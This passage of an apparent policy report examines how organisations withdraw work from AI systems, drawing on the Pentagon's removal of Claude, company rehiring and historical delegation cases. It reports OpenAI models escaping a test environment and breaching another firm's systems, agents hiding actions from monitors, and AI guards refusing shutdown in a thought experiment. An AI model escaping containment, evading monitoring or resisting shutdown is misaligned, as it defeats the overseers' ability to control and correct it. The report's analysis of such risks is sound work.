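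The B61 bomb project gives some evidence that people need experience of the work to judge it well. GAO reported that the Air Force officer overseeing the project lacked the necessary technical and managerial expertise and did not warn the Air Force about serious concerns over the testing. Reviewers from Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, were among those who recommended delaying production for more tests. The NNSA went ahead to keep to its schedule, so the reviewers' competence did not help much without the power to stop the work.

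Shen and Tamkin's results are less clear on whether people must do a kind of work themselves to learn to judge it. The gap between their two groups was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to check an AI programmer. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI did better because they had made more errors and fixed them on their own. But the two participants with the highest average score had let the AI write their code and then questioned it until they understood it. A larger trial might find that people can learn to judge work this way without first doing it themselves. That would be the only way to learn to judge work that has always been beyond human ability.

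## What it has cost to withdraw work from AI systems

Organisations have only recently begun to withdraw work from AI systems, and most of those that did had been disappointed by the results. The main exception is the US Department of Defense, whose leaders ordered staff in 2026 to stop using Anthropic's Claude, even though many of the staff preferred it to the alternatives.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

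Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* notes that Anthropic was one of four AI companies to win defence contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. In September, the Pentagon demanded that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to a court petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it dropped all its restrictions except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon rejected these as well, arguing that the law already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic.

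This drift was unusually visible because Anthropic had announced what it would not let Claude do. The Pentagon needed no expertise to discover those limits.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his department six months to phase it out. The war with Iran began the next day, and the military used Claude in it. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first time the government had done this to an American company. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that on 6 March the department gave commanders 180 days to remove Claude, and contractors the same time to stop using it in defence work. The department's chief information officer would consider exemptions only for critical operations with no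 viable alternative.

### Seven months of migration

In a Reuters report published in Military Times in March, Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir, which makes Maven, the military's intelligence and targeting platform, would have to rebuild parts that relied on Claude. Staff would also lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data. In Williamson's terms, these were highly specific assets.

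Some tasks went back to people. An official told Reuters that staff were now querying large datasets by hand in programs like Microsoft Excel, and called the change wasteful. The staff could evidently still do some of Claude's work, but probably not as fast. A retired admiral told CBS News that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day in Iran, with AI doing work that used to take days of analysis.

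Much of the resistance came from Claude's users. Some Pentagon staff delayed replacing Claude because they were still building automated workflows with it. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, hoping for a settlement before the deadline. Like the tenured professors in Marino and colleagues' example, they could undermine an order they were supposed to carry out.

By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, including everything on Maven "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he also said Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude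 and found xAI's Grok far faster. Michael was defending his own department's policy, and in March a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question, though the models may have improved by September.

Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features missing from the government's platform, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison provides little evidence about which model is better.

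On 5 October the department said it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". A BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline cited several people who said the military was still using Claude the week before, for intelligence work and operations against Iran. Some said this included work through Maven, which contradicts Michael's account. The department's statement could still be true, since Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives 30 September as the department's deadline for ending all work with Anthropic.

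Michael later gave a narrower answer. When a CNBC interviewer asked him on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said "Not for sort of war activities" and "not for our supply chain activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer did not rule out other uses. In May he had described Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities, as a separate matter for the whole government.

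If the October statement is right, the removal took a little over seven months, about five weeks longer than Hegseth had allowed but much shorter than Saunders had forecast. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, saw the delay as a sign that such systems are painful to remove once integrated. The full cost is unknown, but would include rebuilt software and lost working time as well as the new contracts.

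The Pentagon mostly replaced one agent with another, and its analysts took back only some tasks during the transition. This resembles the late case in the earlier cost test, in which leaving is worthwhile only if a rival agent can take over the work. Michael also said the department had been wrong to rely on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute. Using several suppliers should make the next switch easier, as long as staff do not again build most of their tools around one of them.

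### The courts and the supplier

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court. On 27 August a judge in California struck down the designation made under a law on sabotage by an "adversary", and found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, because the second law covers manipulation by "any person" and does not require hostile intent. The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Claude from its systems and from contractors' defence work.

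Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The court had not decided two days later, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. If Anthropic wins, contractors might be able to use Claude in defence work again, but the Pentagon probably would not have to buy it.

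The government got rid of an AI agent but did not persuade its supplier, Anthropic, to drop its two restrictions. Anthropic went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. Its defence contract, worth at most $200 million, was about 0.01% of that. The designation threatened more than this contract because it also affected sales to defence firms, but Anthropic still did not give way.

### Companies that brought people back

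Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service roles in July 2025 after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union said that calls were rising and that the bank was asking staff to work overtime. The bank reversed the cuts on 21 August. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* quotes the bank's explanation that it had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations". The bank thus admitted that it had misjudged how many people it needed, but it did not say that the bot had failed.

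Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had boasted that its chatbot could do the work of hundreds of customer service workers. It began recruiting people again in 2025, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had relied too heavily on the chatbot to cut costs. Klarna narrowed the chatbot's powers without removing it, and still uses AI for routine questions while leaving harder ones to people.

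Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over three years, after AI tools for quality control fell short of expectations. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* points out that Ford never said it had dismissed all of them because of AI. Some had worked for its suppliers. The engineers fixed defects and taught younger staff, and Ford then came first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality. But a spokesperson told the Associated Press, in an article carried by Boston 25 News, that AI had also been an important part of the improvement, so Ford's results cannot show how well the engineers would have done without it.

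These decisions were fairly easy because the AI had apparently done worse than the companies had hoped. In the cost test, such a company has little or no loss of performance to weigh against the gain from withdrawing the work. It would face a much harder choice if the system did the work better than any employee but also drifted from what the company wanted.

### What the rehiring surveys measure

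The most quoted figure comes from a survey of more than 2,000 US hiring managers by the staffing firm Robert Half, which has described the result in two ways. *The AI hiring paradox* reports that three in ten employers cut positions after adopting AI and later restored them. In *Is the UK set for a wave of AI correction recruitment?*, the figure is 32% of the managers who had cut a role primarily because of AI. These are very different claims. If 500 of 2,000 managers had cut a role, for example, 32% of them would be 160 people, or 8% of the sample.

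The second version is more plausible, partly because Orgvue, a workforce planning company, also found that 32% of organisations that had dismissed people because of AI later had to rehire. But a restored job does not necessarily mean that the AI failed. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* reports that 38% of managers in the Canadian survey cited growing demand as a reason, the same share that said AI needed more human oversight than expected. Robert Half also earns money when companies hire.

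The job cuts may have had little to do with AI. Axios' *“Boomerang” hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports that Visier, which found rising rates of rehiring in data on 2.4 million employees, thinks AI can be a "very convenient explanation for layoffs". But companies have reason to keep quiet about reversals, so there may be more than the public cases show.

Careerminds, which helps companies with redundancies, surveyed 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous year. According to Tilo (2026), in *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI driven cuts*, 52.1% said they had rehired for some of the lost roles within six months. Because the layoffs were so recent, the survey misses companies that rehire after two or three years. Careerminds also found that a third of employers spent more on restaffing than they had saved with AI, according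 to Barrientos in *The AI Boomerang*.

Former employees may also want better terms to return. People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI* describes a survey in which almost half of US workers said they would want a significant pay rise to go back to an employer that had laid them off, and 43% would want written guarantees of job security. Only 6.6% would refuse under any circumstances, so most companies could still get the skills back if they met these demands.

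### OpenAI's pauses

A developer can stop an AI system more directly than a customer can. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. OpenAI soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

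OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August its largest planned run and much of the work on its forthcoming model Astra were still on hold, though smaller training runs continued. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. Monitoring continues to add roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

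In September a model in training used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October, although OpenAI announced this only on 23 October. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the models now train without internet access, so OpenAI returned the work to them with narrower powers.

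OpenAI needed AI to make the restart safer. It had teams of agents attack its research environment, and they found vulnerabilities in almost every service that gave them limited internet access. Human reviewers found problems too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had discovered a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation has verified this.

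OpenAI's pauses show that a developer can stop its most capable systems for days or weeks. They are weak evidence that the developer could manage without those systems, because much of the work was postponed.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Time | Known cost | What replaced the AI | Human skill available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, 2026 | About 7 months, if use has ended | No total; lost agents and working time | Mainly rival models | Enough for some manual searches |
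| Commonwealth Bank, 2025 | Under 2 months | Not disclosed | 45 restored roles | Existing staff |
| Klarna, from 2025 | No end date given | Not disclosed | People, for harder questions | New recruits |
| Ford, to 2026 | 3 years | Not disclosed | 350 engineers working alongside AI | Veterans from Ford and its suppliers |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | 2 weeks for some training, longer for other work | "Great cost and delays"; 20% monitoring overhead | Nothing for much of the work | Not tested |
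| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days | Not disclosed | Nothing for the paused training | Not tested |

The times are not strictly comparable, because Ford was rebuilding a group of experts while OpenAI was waiting to restart. Still, Commonwealth Bank probably benefited from reversing its decision within weeks, before its staff had scattered or forgotten the work. Ford took much longer, but experienced engineers were still available. The Pentagon could not have replaced Claude with analysts so easily in the middle of a war, and it stopped using Claude mainly by switching to other AI suppliers.

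IBM is planning for a future shortage of experienced staff. It says its AI assistant resolves 94% of routine personnel questions and people handle the remaining 6%. The company plans to triple entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026. Its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said that without such recruits "there's no pipeline" three to five years later.

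## How far human precedents apply to AI agents

Organisations have withdrawn work from AI systems only a few times, so most of the evidence on taking back authority still comes from cases involving ministers, managers, officials and contractors. Some writers think this evidence also applies to AI. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that certain AI systems already act less like tools than like a fourth power in society, beside the people, the state and business. They propose containing these systems much as constitutions contain governments, by dividing power so that each of the four can check the others. Rost (2026) doubts in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that such checks would work on an agent far more capable than the people checking it.

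### Where AI systems differ from human agents

Greater ability is only one of the differences, and some of the others favour the principal.

| | Human agents | AI systems | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifespan | Age and die, as Mazarin did | Do not age, but developers retire old models | The agent, slightly |
| Working time | Need rest, and can be in only one place | Run day and night in many copies | The agent |
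| Unity | Quarrel and desert one another | Copies of one model may all act alike | Usually the agent |
| Upkeep | Need pay | Need electricity and hardware that people own | The principal |
| Character | Hard to change | Developers can retrain them or restore an earlier version | The developer |
| Succession | A successor has to learn the job | A new model can start at once, though its tools may need rebuilding | The principal |
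| Knowledge | Leaves with the staff | Can survive in a saved copy | Whoever holds the copy |

Louis XIV could wait for his chief minister to die before taking back the authority he had delegated. An insurer's AI claims system will not age and die, but its developer will withdraw the model, probably within a few years, and the insurer will then have to choose again how to handle claims. The easiest choice will often be the same developer's next model, so the insurer may not use the chance to take back authority.

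Retraining has no close equivalent in the historical cases, since no emperor could have turned Oboi into a loyal regent overnight. But this power belongs to the developer. The Pentagon could stop using Claude, but it could not make Anthropic drop its restrictions. Similarly, whoever owns the computers can cut a system off, provided no copy is running elsewhere.

### When the police and soldiers are AI systems too

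Monarchs who dismissed a powerful minister needed soldiers and officials to obey them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect judges, police and soldiers to keep enforcing the law by default, because anyone who deviates alone risks punishment and changes little. This reasoning is reasonable for people, who each decide for themselves, but it applies poorly to copies of a single AI model, which may all decide the same way.

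Suppose a president orders ten units of guards to shut down an AI system that runs her ministries, and she needs at least six of them to obey. If the units are human and each has an independent 70% chance of obeying, she succeeds about 85% of the time. If they are robots running one model that has a 70% chance of obeying, they all obey or all refuse, so she succeeds 70% of the time. If the chance of obedience is 30% instead, she succeeds about 5% of the time with the human units and 30% with the robots. A shared model therefore makes success less likely for a principal whom most soldiers would have obeyed and more likely for one whom most would have defied. The second kind of principal may be a tyrant, in which case soldiers who disobey protect everyone else.

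The president could at least rehearse by giving the order to copies of the model thousands of times in simulation, whereas a king who tried out a dismissal on his own guards would have revealed his plan. Rehearsal is less useful if the model can recognise a test, and useless if the guards take their orders through the system she wants to shut down. As long as people do most of the police and military work, though, the lesson from the monarchs applies fairly directly.

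### Rost's six tests

Rost argues that theories of good government all assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled think in roughly the same way and at roughly the same level. He draws six tests from these theories and from AI safety research, and considers an arrangement inadequate if it fails any one of them. He applies the tests first to existing institutions and then to a hypothetical AI system.

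| Test | What it requires | Existing example | Result for the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Software that advises judges on sentences | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Overseers can see what the agent does, demand reasons and impose penalties | Central banks | Weak, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the agent or shut it down | Roman dictators | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
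| Non-domination | People can contest the agent's power over them | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | The agent handles only what lower levels of government cannot | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Government can carry on if the agent fails | Financial regulation since 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

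Existing expert bodies are a milder case because their overseers can still judge them. Legislators know less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but even if the bank explains itself badly, they can use their own economists to tell whether inflation is on target, question the bank's head and eventually choose another. The sentencing software that Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered in 2016 was harder to judge only because its maker kept the method secret. A statistician who saw the method could have understood it. Rost thinks people might be unable to follow a far more capable system even if they could see all its workings.

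He imagines a single system that is much more capable than any human institution at most of the work of governing. He gives it a limited mandate that people must renew regularly and can override, and he assumes that it at least tries to do its job. It still fails four of the tests. Several checks also weaken at once, because explanations, penalties and challenges all depend on overseers who can tell good work from bad. The mandate also tends to grow, because lawmakers who see the system do well give it more work, crises push it beyond its limits, and the boundaries between policy areas are already vague.

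Corrigibility matters most to whether authority can be taken back, and Rost does not count it among the four definite failures. He thinks a system might accept correction because its designers gave it that aim or made evasion impossible, though nobody has shown how to do either at that level of ability. It might also accept correction for reasons of its own, such as keeping people's trust. So even on his account, nobody has shown that delegation to such a system must be irreversible.

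### Whether Rost assumes his conclusion

Part of the conclusion is true by definition, because Rost calls an inequality of ability "radical" once overseers can no longer judge the agent well enough for the usual checks to work. He considers the objection that tests taken from democratic theory were bound to reject an agent nobody can understand. He replies that rigged tests would also have rejected every existing institution, and his did not. That is a fair defence of the tests as a way of comparing ordinary institutions, but it does not show that greater ability puts an agent beyond human judgement, which the argument depends on.

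The answer probably varies with the task. A railway timetable no human planner could have devised may still be easy to check for clashes, and passengers will notice if the trains are late. Rost partly allows for this when he suggests confining such a system to areas where people can assess the results. The failure on resilience comes from his choice to imagine only one system. He accepts that several could check one another, although they might share errors.

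He is also quick to infer power from ability. A system could forecast the economy better than any finance ministry and still be unable to stop an engineer from cutting off its electricity. It might talk the engineer out of it, so the gap in ability can still be dangerous. But how well a particular safeguard holds up does not follow from the definition of a very capable agent, and people can test it, at least on weaker systems.

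The historical cases are another reason for caution about Rost's argument, since the Kangxi emperor did not need to understand Oboi's work to have him arrested. A principal needs understanding mainly to know when to take authority back and to govern well afterwards, and Rost's argument is strongest on these two points.

### Authority that a principal cannot revoke

The law on delegation mostly favours the principal. *Irrevocable Proxies* (DeMott, 2008) explains that under the common law of agency, a principal always has the power to end an agent's authority, even after contracting not to. If an insurer hires a firm to settle claims for five years and dismisses it after two, the insurer may owe damages for breach of contract, but the firm can no longer settle claims in the insurer's name.

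An exception applies to a power that protects the holder's own interest. Section 3.12 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, calls this a "power given as security". For example, a borrower might give a lender the power to sell her warehouse if she fails to repay a loan. She cannot cancel that power while she owes the money, because it exists to protect the lender against her. The power must protect the holder's title to property or secure a duty that exists apart from the agency, so an agent cannot make its authority permanent just because it would lose fees. DeMott notes that the holder of such a power is not, strictly speaking, an agent.

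An irrevocable shareholder proxy is a common example. Statutes differ on who may hold one. Michigan's *Nonprofit Corporation Act* (1982) includes creditors who lend in return for the proxy and, in some circumstances, people hired as directors, officers or employees.

In *Daniel v. Hawkins* (Valihura, 2023), the Delaware Supreme Court considered a proxy that had lasted more than 20 years. In 1997 the founder of a drug venture had to give up control because he had not told investors about his legal troubles. He gave three investors an irrevocable proxy over all 100 shares of the company that controlled the venture. A partnership later acquired 75 of the shares and agreed to be bound by the proxy. The partnership could not revoke the proxy, but the court held that it could sell its shares to an outside buyer free of the proxy, whose wording covered only particular owners. Delaware courts read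 such proxies narrowly because they separate control of a company from the financial stake in it. A government that had granted a similar power over its own finances could not escape it through a sale.

An AI system cannot hold a power of this kind today, because it cannot own property or lend money. Its supplier can do both.

### Contract and property rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein want to give AI systems some of these rights to protect humans. They are writing about systems that are roughly as capable as people and have their own goals. Under current law, a system's owner can delete or retrain it and keeps everything it earns, so the system gains nothing by cooperating.

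In their model, people and AI systems each get 3,000 if neither attacks the other. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. An "attack" by people includes shutting a system down or retraining it, so much of what a principal would call taking back authority counts as an attack.

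Salib and Goldstein do not think a right not to be switched off would solve the problem on its own. It would benefit AI systems only at people's expense, and people would be tempted to withdraw it later. Trade benefits both sides, so they propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. For example, a system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 to each side and an attack is worth 5,000, then 1,667 trades are worth more than an attack.

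They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more trades. This is wrong if the discount is large. If each trade is worth 1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 300. The total can exceed 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. The discount may easily be that small with thousands of trades a day, but the same arithmetic applies to the risk that trade stops. If each trade has a 0.1% chance of being the last, the expected total is 3,000, which is less than the gain from attacking.

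Trade might stop because people had nothing left to sell. Salib and Goldstein think human work could keep some value even if AI systems were better at everything, because the systems' time would be worth more on other tasks. They concede that their proposal fails if that value disappears. Even in the favourable version of the model, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too.

The proposal would also take away much of the control that owners now have. An insurer could still end its contract with a claims system, as it could with a human contractor, but it could no longer delete or retrain the system at will. If the system had lent the insurer money, the system might hold voting rights or a power of sale as security, and the insurer could not revoke these until it had repaid the loan. Salib and Goldstein would grant property rights to systems that do not share human values.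 In arguing for owners' control, Fabien Roger assumed that no powerful society would do this.

Human precedents would then fit AI systems better, but the closest ones are discouraging. Louis XVI had to restore the tax farmers' lease because he also borrowed from them, and Muhammad Ali could defy the sultan because he had his own revenue and soldiers.

Salib and Goldstein would limit the danger by denying AI systems any right to copy or improve themselves, and by making their other rights conditional on not buying weapons or political influence. They also address the worry that granting rights early could create a "point of no return". They reply that people would want to revoke the rights only after an AI system had done something frightening, such as trying and failing to seize power, and that the public would then unite to override those rights.

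That may be true of a sudden attack, but a system that slowly and legally became a government's main lender would give the public no such moment. The reply also weakens the case for granting the rights at all, because AI systems have less reason to cooperate if they expect people to cancel those rights after the first bad scare.

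## Arrangements meant to keep delegation reversible

On the conditional view, delegation to a capable agent stays reversible only if the principal maintains the means of reversing it from the start. A principal who waits for a bad scare before trying to take authority back may find that her staff have gone and that no other supplier is ready. Sienicki and Sienicki come close to this view. They think people can keep meaningful control without supervising every action or understanding every component, as long as their institutions can still challenge decisions and revise the arrangements.

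The conditional view is only as good as the arrangements it relies on. All of them have drawbacks even when nothing is wrong, and several have failed when they were needed.

### Sunset clauses and surveillance law

A sunset clause ends a grant of power on a fixed date unless the principal renews it. Since the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has needed a new law to cancel a president's use of a delegated power. A power with a sunset clause expires without a vote, so either house can end it by declining to renew it. This gives each house roughly the veto it lost in *Chadha*, but only every few years, when the grant is up for renewal. Sunset clauses do not help with emergency declarations, which the president can renew himself.

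Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from American phone and internet companies without a separate court order for each target. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports nearly 350,000 targets a year. Some targets write to Americans, whose messages then also end up in the government's databases. For almost two decades, legislators from both parties have tried and failed to make officials get a court's approval before searching for an American's messages.

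| Date | What Congress did | Changes to the power |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | Renewed it for five years | None |
| January 2018 | Renewed it for six years | Minor |
| December 2023 | Extended it for four months inside the annual defence bill | None |
| April 2024 | Renewed it for two years | New limits on FBI searches; a warrant rule failed on a tied House vote |
| April 2026 | Extended it twice, for less than two months in all | None |
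| June 2026 | Let it lapse | |

The early renewals of Section 702 were close to routine. In 2026 the House rejected a five-year renewal and blocked an 18-month one that President Trump had repeatedly urged Republicans to back (Kim, 2026, *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law*). The House later passed a three-year version combined with a ban on a central bank digital currency, but the Senate refused to take it up. Bloomberg Law's *Can the US Block Terror Plots With Lapsed Spy Power* (2026) reports that Democrats then blocked further extensions because they objected to Trump's choice of acting intelligence director. A last short extension failed in the House on 11 June, and Section 702 lapsed the next day, for the first time since 2008.

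The lapse was partly an accident. Most House members had voted for some form of renewal, and the final obstacles had little to do with surveillance.

The lapse of Section 702 has also changed little so far. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders issued before the lapse stay in force until they expire. The surveillance court approved a year of collection on 17 March 2026, so the agencies can continue until March 2027. Companies still have to comply. The Brennan Center points out that in 2008 Yahoo refused to obey a directive issued under an earlier law that had lapsed, and the court ruled against it. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. If Congress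 does nothing by March, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause.

This nine-month delay probably made it easier for Congress to let the power lapse. Michigan Public (2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. Few legislators would want to be responsible for losing that overnight. Because the court orders were still in force, they could refuse to renew the law and keep negotiating, which made their threat to withhold renewal more credible. The lapse will not test whether Congress can do without the power until the orders expire.

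Three other surveillance powers lapsed in March 2020, including one that let the FBI demand many kinds of business records. Both houses passed versions of a renewal bill, but Trump threatened a veto, House leaders dropped the final vote in May, and Congress never revived the powers. The FBI could still use them in investigations that had begun before the lapse. They were also easier to give up than Section 702, since the government had never used one of them and had already shut down its main phone-records programme under another.

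Renewal tends to become routine when the principal relies heavily on the agent's work and expects to lose it as soon as the authority lapses. Renewal is also more likely when supporters can attach it to a bill that has to pass. Senator Mark Warner said in November 2026 that attaching Section 702 to a larger bill was the only way to renew it that year. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes pressure to use the annual defence bill before January, when a new Democratic majority that would probably reform the law takes over. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* reports that more than two dozen advocacy groups opposed this. If the renewal were attached, members who oppose warrantless searches would have to vote against the whole defence bill to stop them. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026)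 reports that the law was still lapsed on 4 December.

A sunset clause also does little for a principal who has learned nothing about the agent's conduct by the expiry date. The FBI's director has told Congress that over 99% of the bureau's searches follow the rules. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critic's account, describes an unpublished court ruling that faulted the government for using filter tools to pull up Americans' messages without logging this as searching. Both claims could be true, because unlogged searches are not audited.

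Even a lapse may not end the activity if the agent can find another legal basis for it, as Trump did with his tariffs. Six days before Section 702 lapsed, two Republican committee chairs asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order to fill the gap.

An insurer's board could adopt a sunset clause under which its claims system's authority expires every December unless the directors vote to extend it. For high-stakes work, Tomašev and colleagues propose much shorter grants: an AI agent gets access only for the length of a task and loses it automatically if its reputation score suddenly drops. Automatic expiry protects a principal who forgets to act. But if software renews the access whenever the scores look good, nobody decides whether the system should still have the job, and the renewals will continue despite any drift the scores miss.

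### Exit terms

The EU Data Act sets exit terms for cloud services, including software that customers use over the internet, by law rather than leaving them to each contract. Since 12 September 2025, a provider has had to let a customer start leaving on no more than two months' notice. It must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if 30 days is technically impossible. Until 12 January 2027, it may charge the customer no more than the move costs it, and from that date it may not charge for switching.

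The ban covers only part of the cost of leaving. In the earlier cost test, moving to a rival cost 20. If that consists of 2 for transferring data, 8 for rebuilding software and 10 for retraining staff, the ban would save the insurer 2. Providers can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, and they can withhold their own intellectual property and trade secrets. An insurer could therefore take its claims records to a new supplier, but probably not the model its old supplier trained on them.

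The law also gives the least protection to the customers most likely to be stuck with a provider. Services built mainly for one customer are exempt from the ban on charges if the provider does not sell them widely. A system like the Post Office's Horizon would probably be exempt.

It is too early to know whether the Data Act will make customers more willing to leave. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers changed provider each year, though some of the rest presumably stayed because they were satisfied. Older evidence suggests that making it easier to leave can also help customers who stay. American companies that changed phone provider could not keep their toll-free numbers until 1993, when regulators made the numbers portable. The economist Brian Viard found that AT&T then accepted lower margins on contracts that included toll-free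 services.

### Keeping people who know the work

A customer with good exit terms still needs someone who can tell when to use them. British nuclear regulators require the operator of a nuclear site to be an "intelligent customer". It may hire contractors, but it must employ enough people who understand the work to specify it, supervise it and judge the result. This keeps the operator able to judge the work, though not necessarily to do it, and costs far less than keeping a second workforce.

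Phoenix, Arizona, also kept the ability to do the work itself. From the late 1970s, the city made its refuse department bid against private firms to serve parts of the city. The department lost the early contests but still collected refuse elsewhere. It cut its costs and won back a large contract in 1984. Paris similarly had people who understood its water system when it took over distribution. Both are successes that people chose to write about, so they show that retained staff can help, but not how often.

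People who keep their jobs can still lose their skills. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an AI system would do more efficiently, so they can still judge its results. They would also have experts write down their reasons for a decision, or list ways it might fail, before approving it. For junior staff, they propose software that tracks each person's progress and assigns work slightly beyond their current ability, with AI help that gradually decreases.

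Suppose an insurer with 100,000 claims a year sends a random 2% of them to people. If one handler can settle 1,000 claims a year, this keeps two handlers in practice. Replacing the system would take 100 handlers, but these two could train others. If each experienced handler can train five newcomers in six months, there would be 12 handlers after six months, 72 after a year, and more than 100 after 18 months, when the insurer could take the work back. Sending 10% of claims to people would keep ten handlers in practice and cut this to a year, but it would cost five times as much.

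The insurer could also use the random claims to compare the handlers' decisions with the system's. Looking into the differences would give it some of the checked cases it needs to judge a rival adviser.

Practice fails if it covers only familiar problems, as it may have for the pilots Casner and colleagues studied, or if people quietly use AI for it. Nobody has measured how much claims handlers would need to practice. Managers looking for savings will also notice two people doing work that a machine does more cheaply, and may cut their jobs, as Congress cut funding for its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

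### A second supplier in regular use

A second supplier is much more useful if it already does some of the work. In 1984 the US Air Force began splitting its orders for fighter engines between General Electric and Pratt & Whitney, its only supplier until then. General Electric got about three-quarters of the first year's engines. Either company could lose part of its share the next year if its price was too high or its quality was poor, and the Air Force could shift orders without waiting for a new engine to be developed. The Air Force claimed large savings and got better warranties, but nobody can know what Pratt & Whitney would have charged as the only supplier.

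The Pentagon decided differently for the F-35 fighter. It cancelled the second engine in 2011, after the government had spent about $3 billion developing it, because finishing it would have cost billions more. The F-35 has depended on Pratt & Whitney for its engines ever since. The Pentagon chose a certain, immediate saving over a benefit that depended on future disputes, which might not happen. It similarly chose to rely on a single AI model, Claude, and one of its officials later called that a mistake.

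For AI agents, Tomašev and colleagues propose contracts that name a backup agent and automatically transfer the task to it if the first agent misses a checkpoint. The first agent would regularly save its partial work in a standard form so that the backup could continue it. This would make switching much easier for tasks that take hours or days. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that switching can become unstable, with tasks passing back and forth between barely qualified agents or one failure setting off many transfers. To prevent this, they suggest waiting periods and rising fees for frequent switches.

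A backup, like a rival adviser, gives little protection if it shares the original's faults. Tomašev and colleagues call heavy dependence on a few underlying models a "cognitive monoculture". A rule that only required a second supplier would not prevent it.

### Audits of who decides

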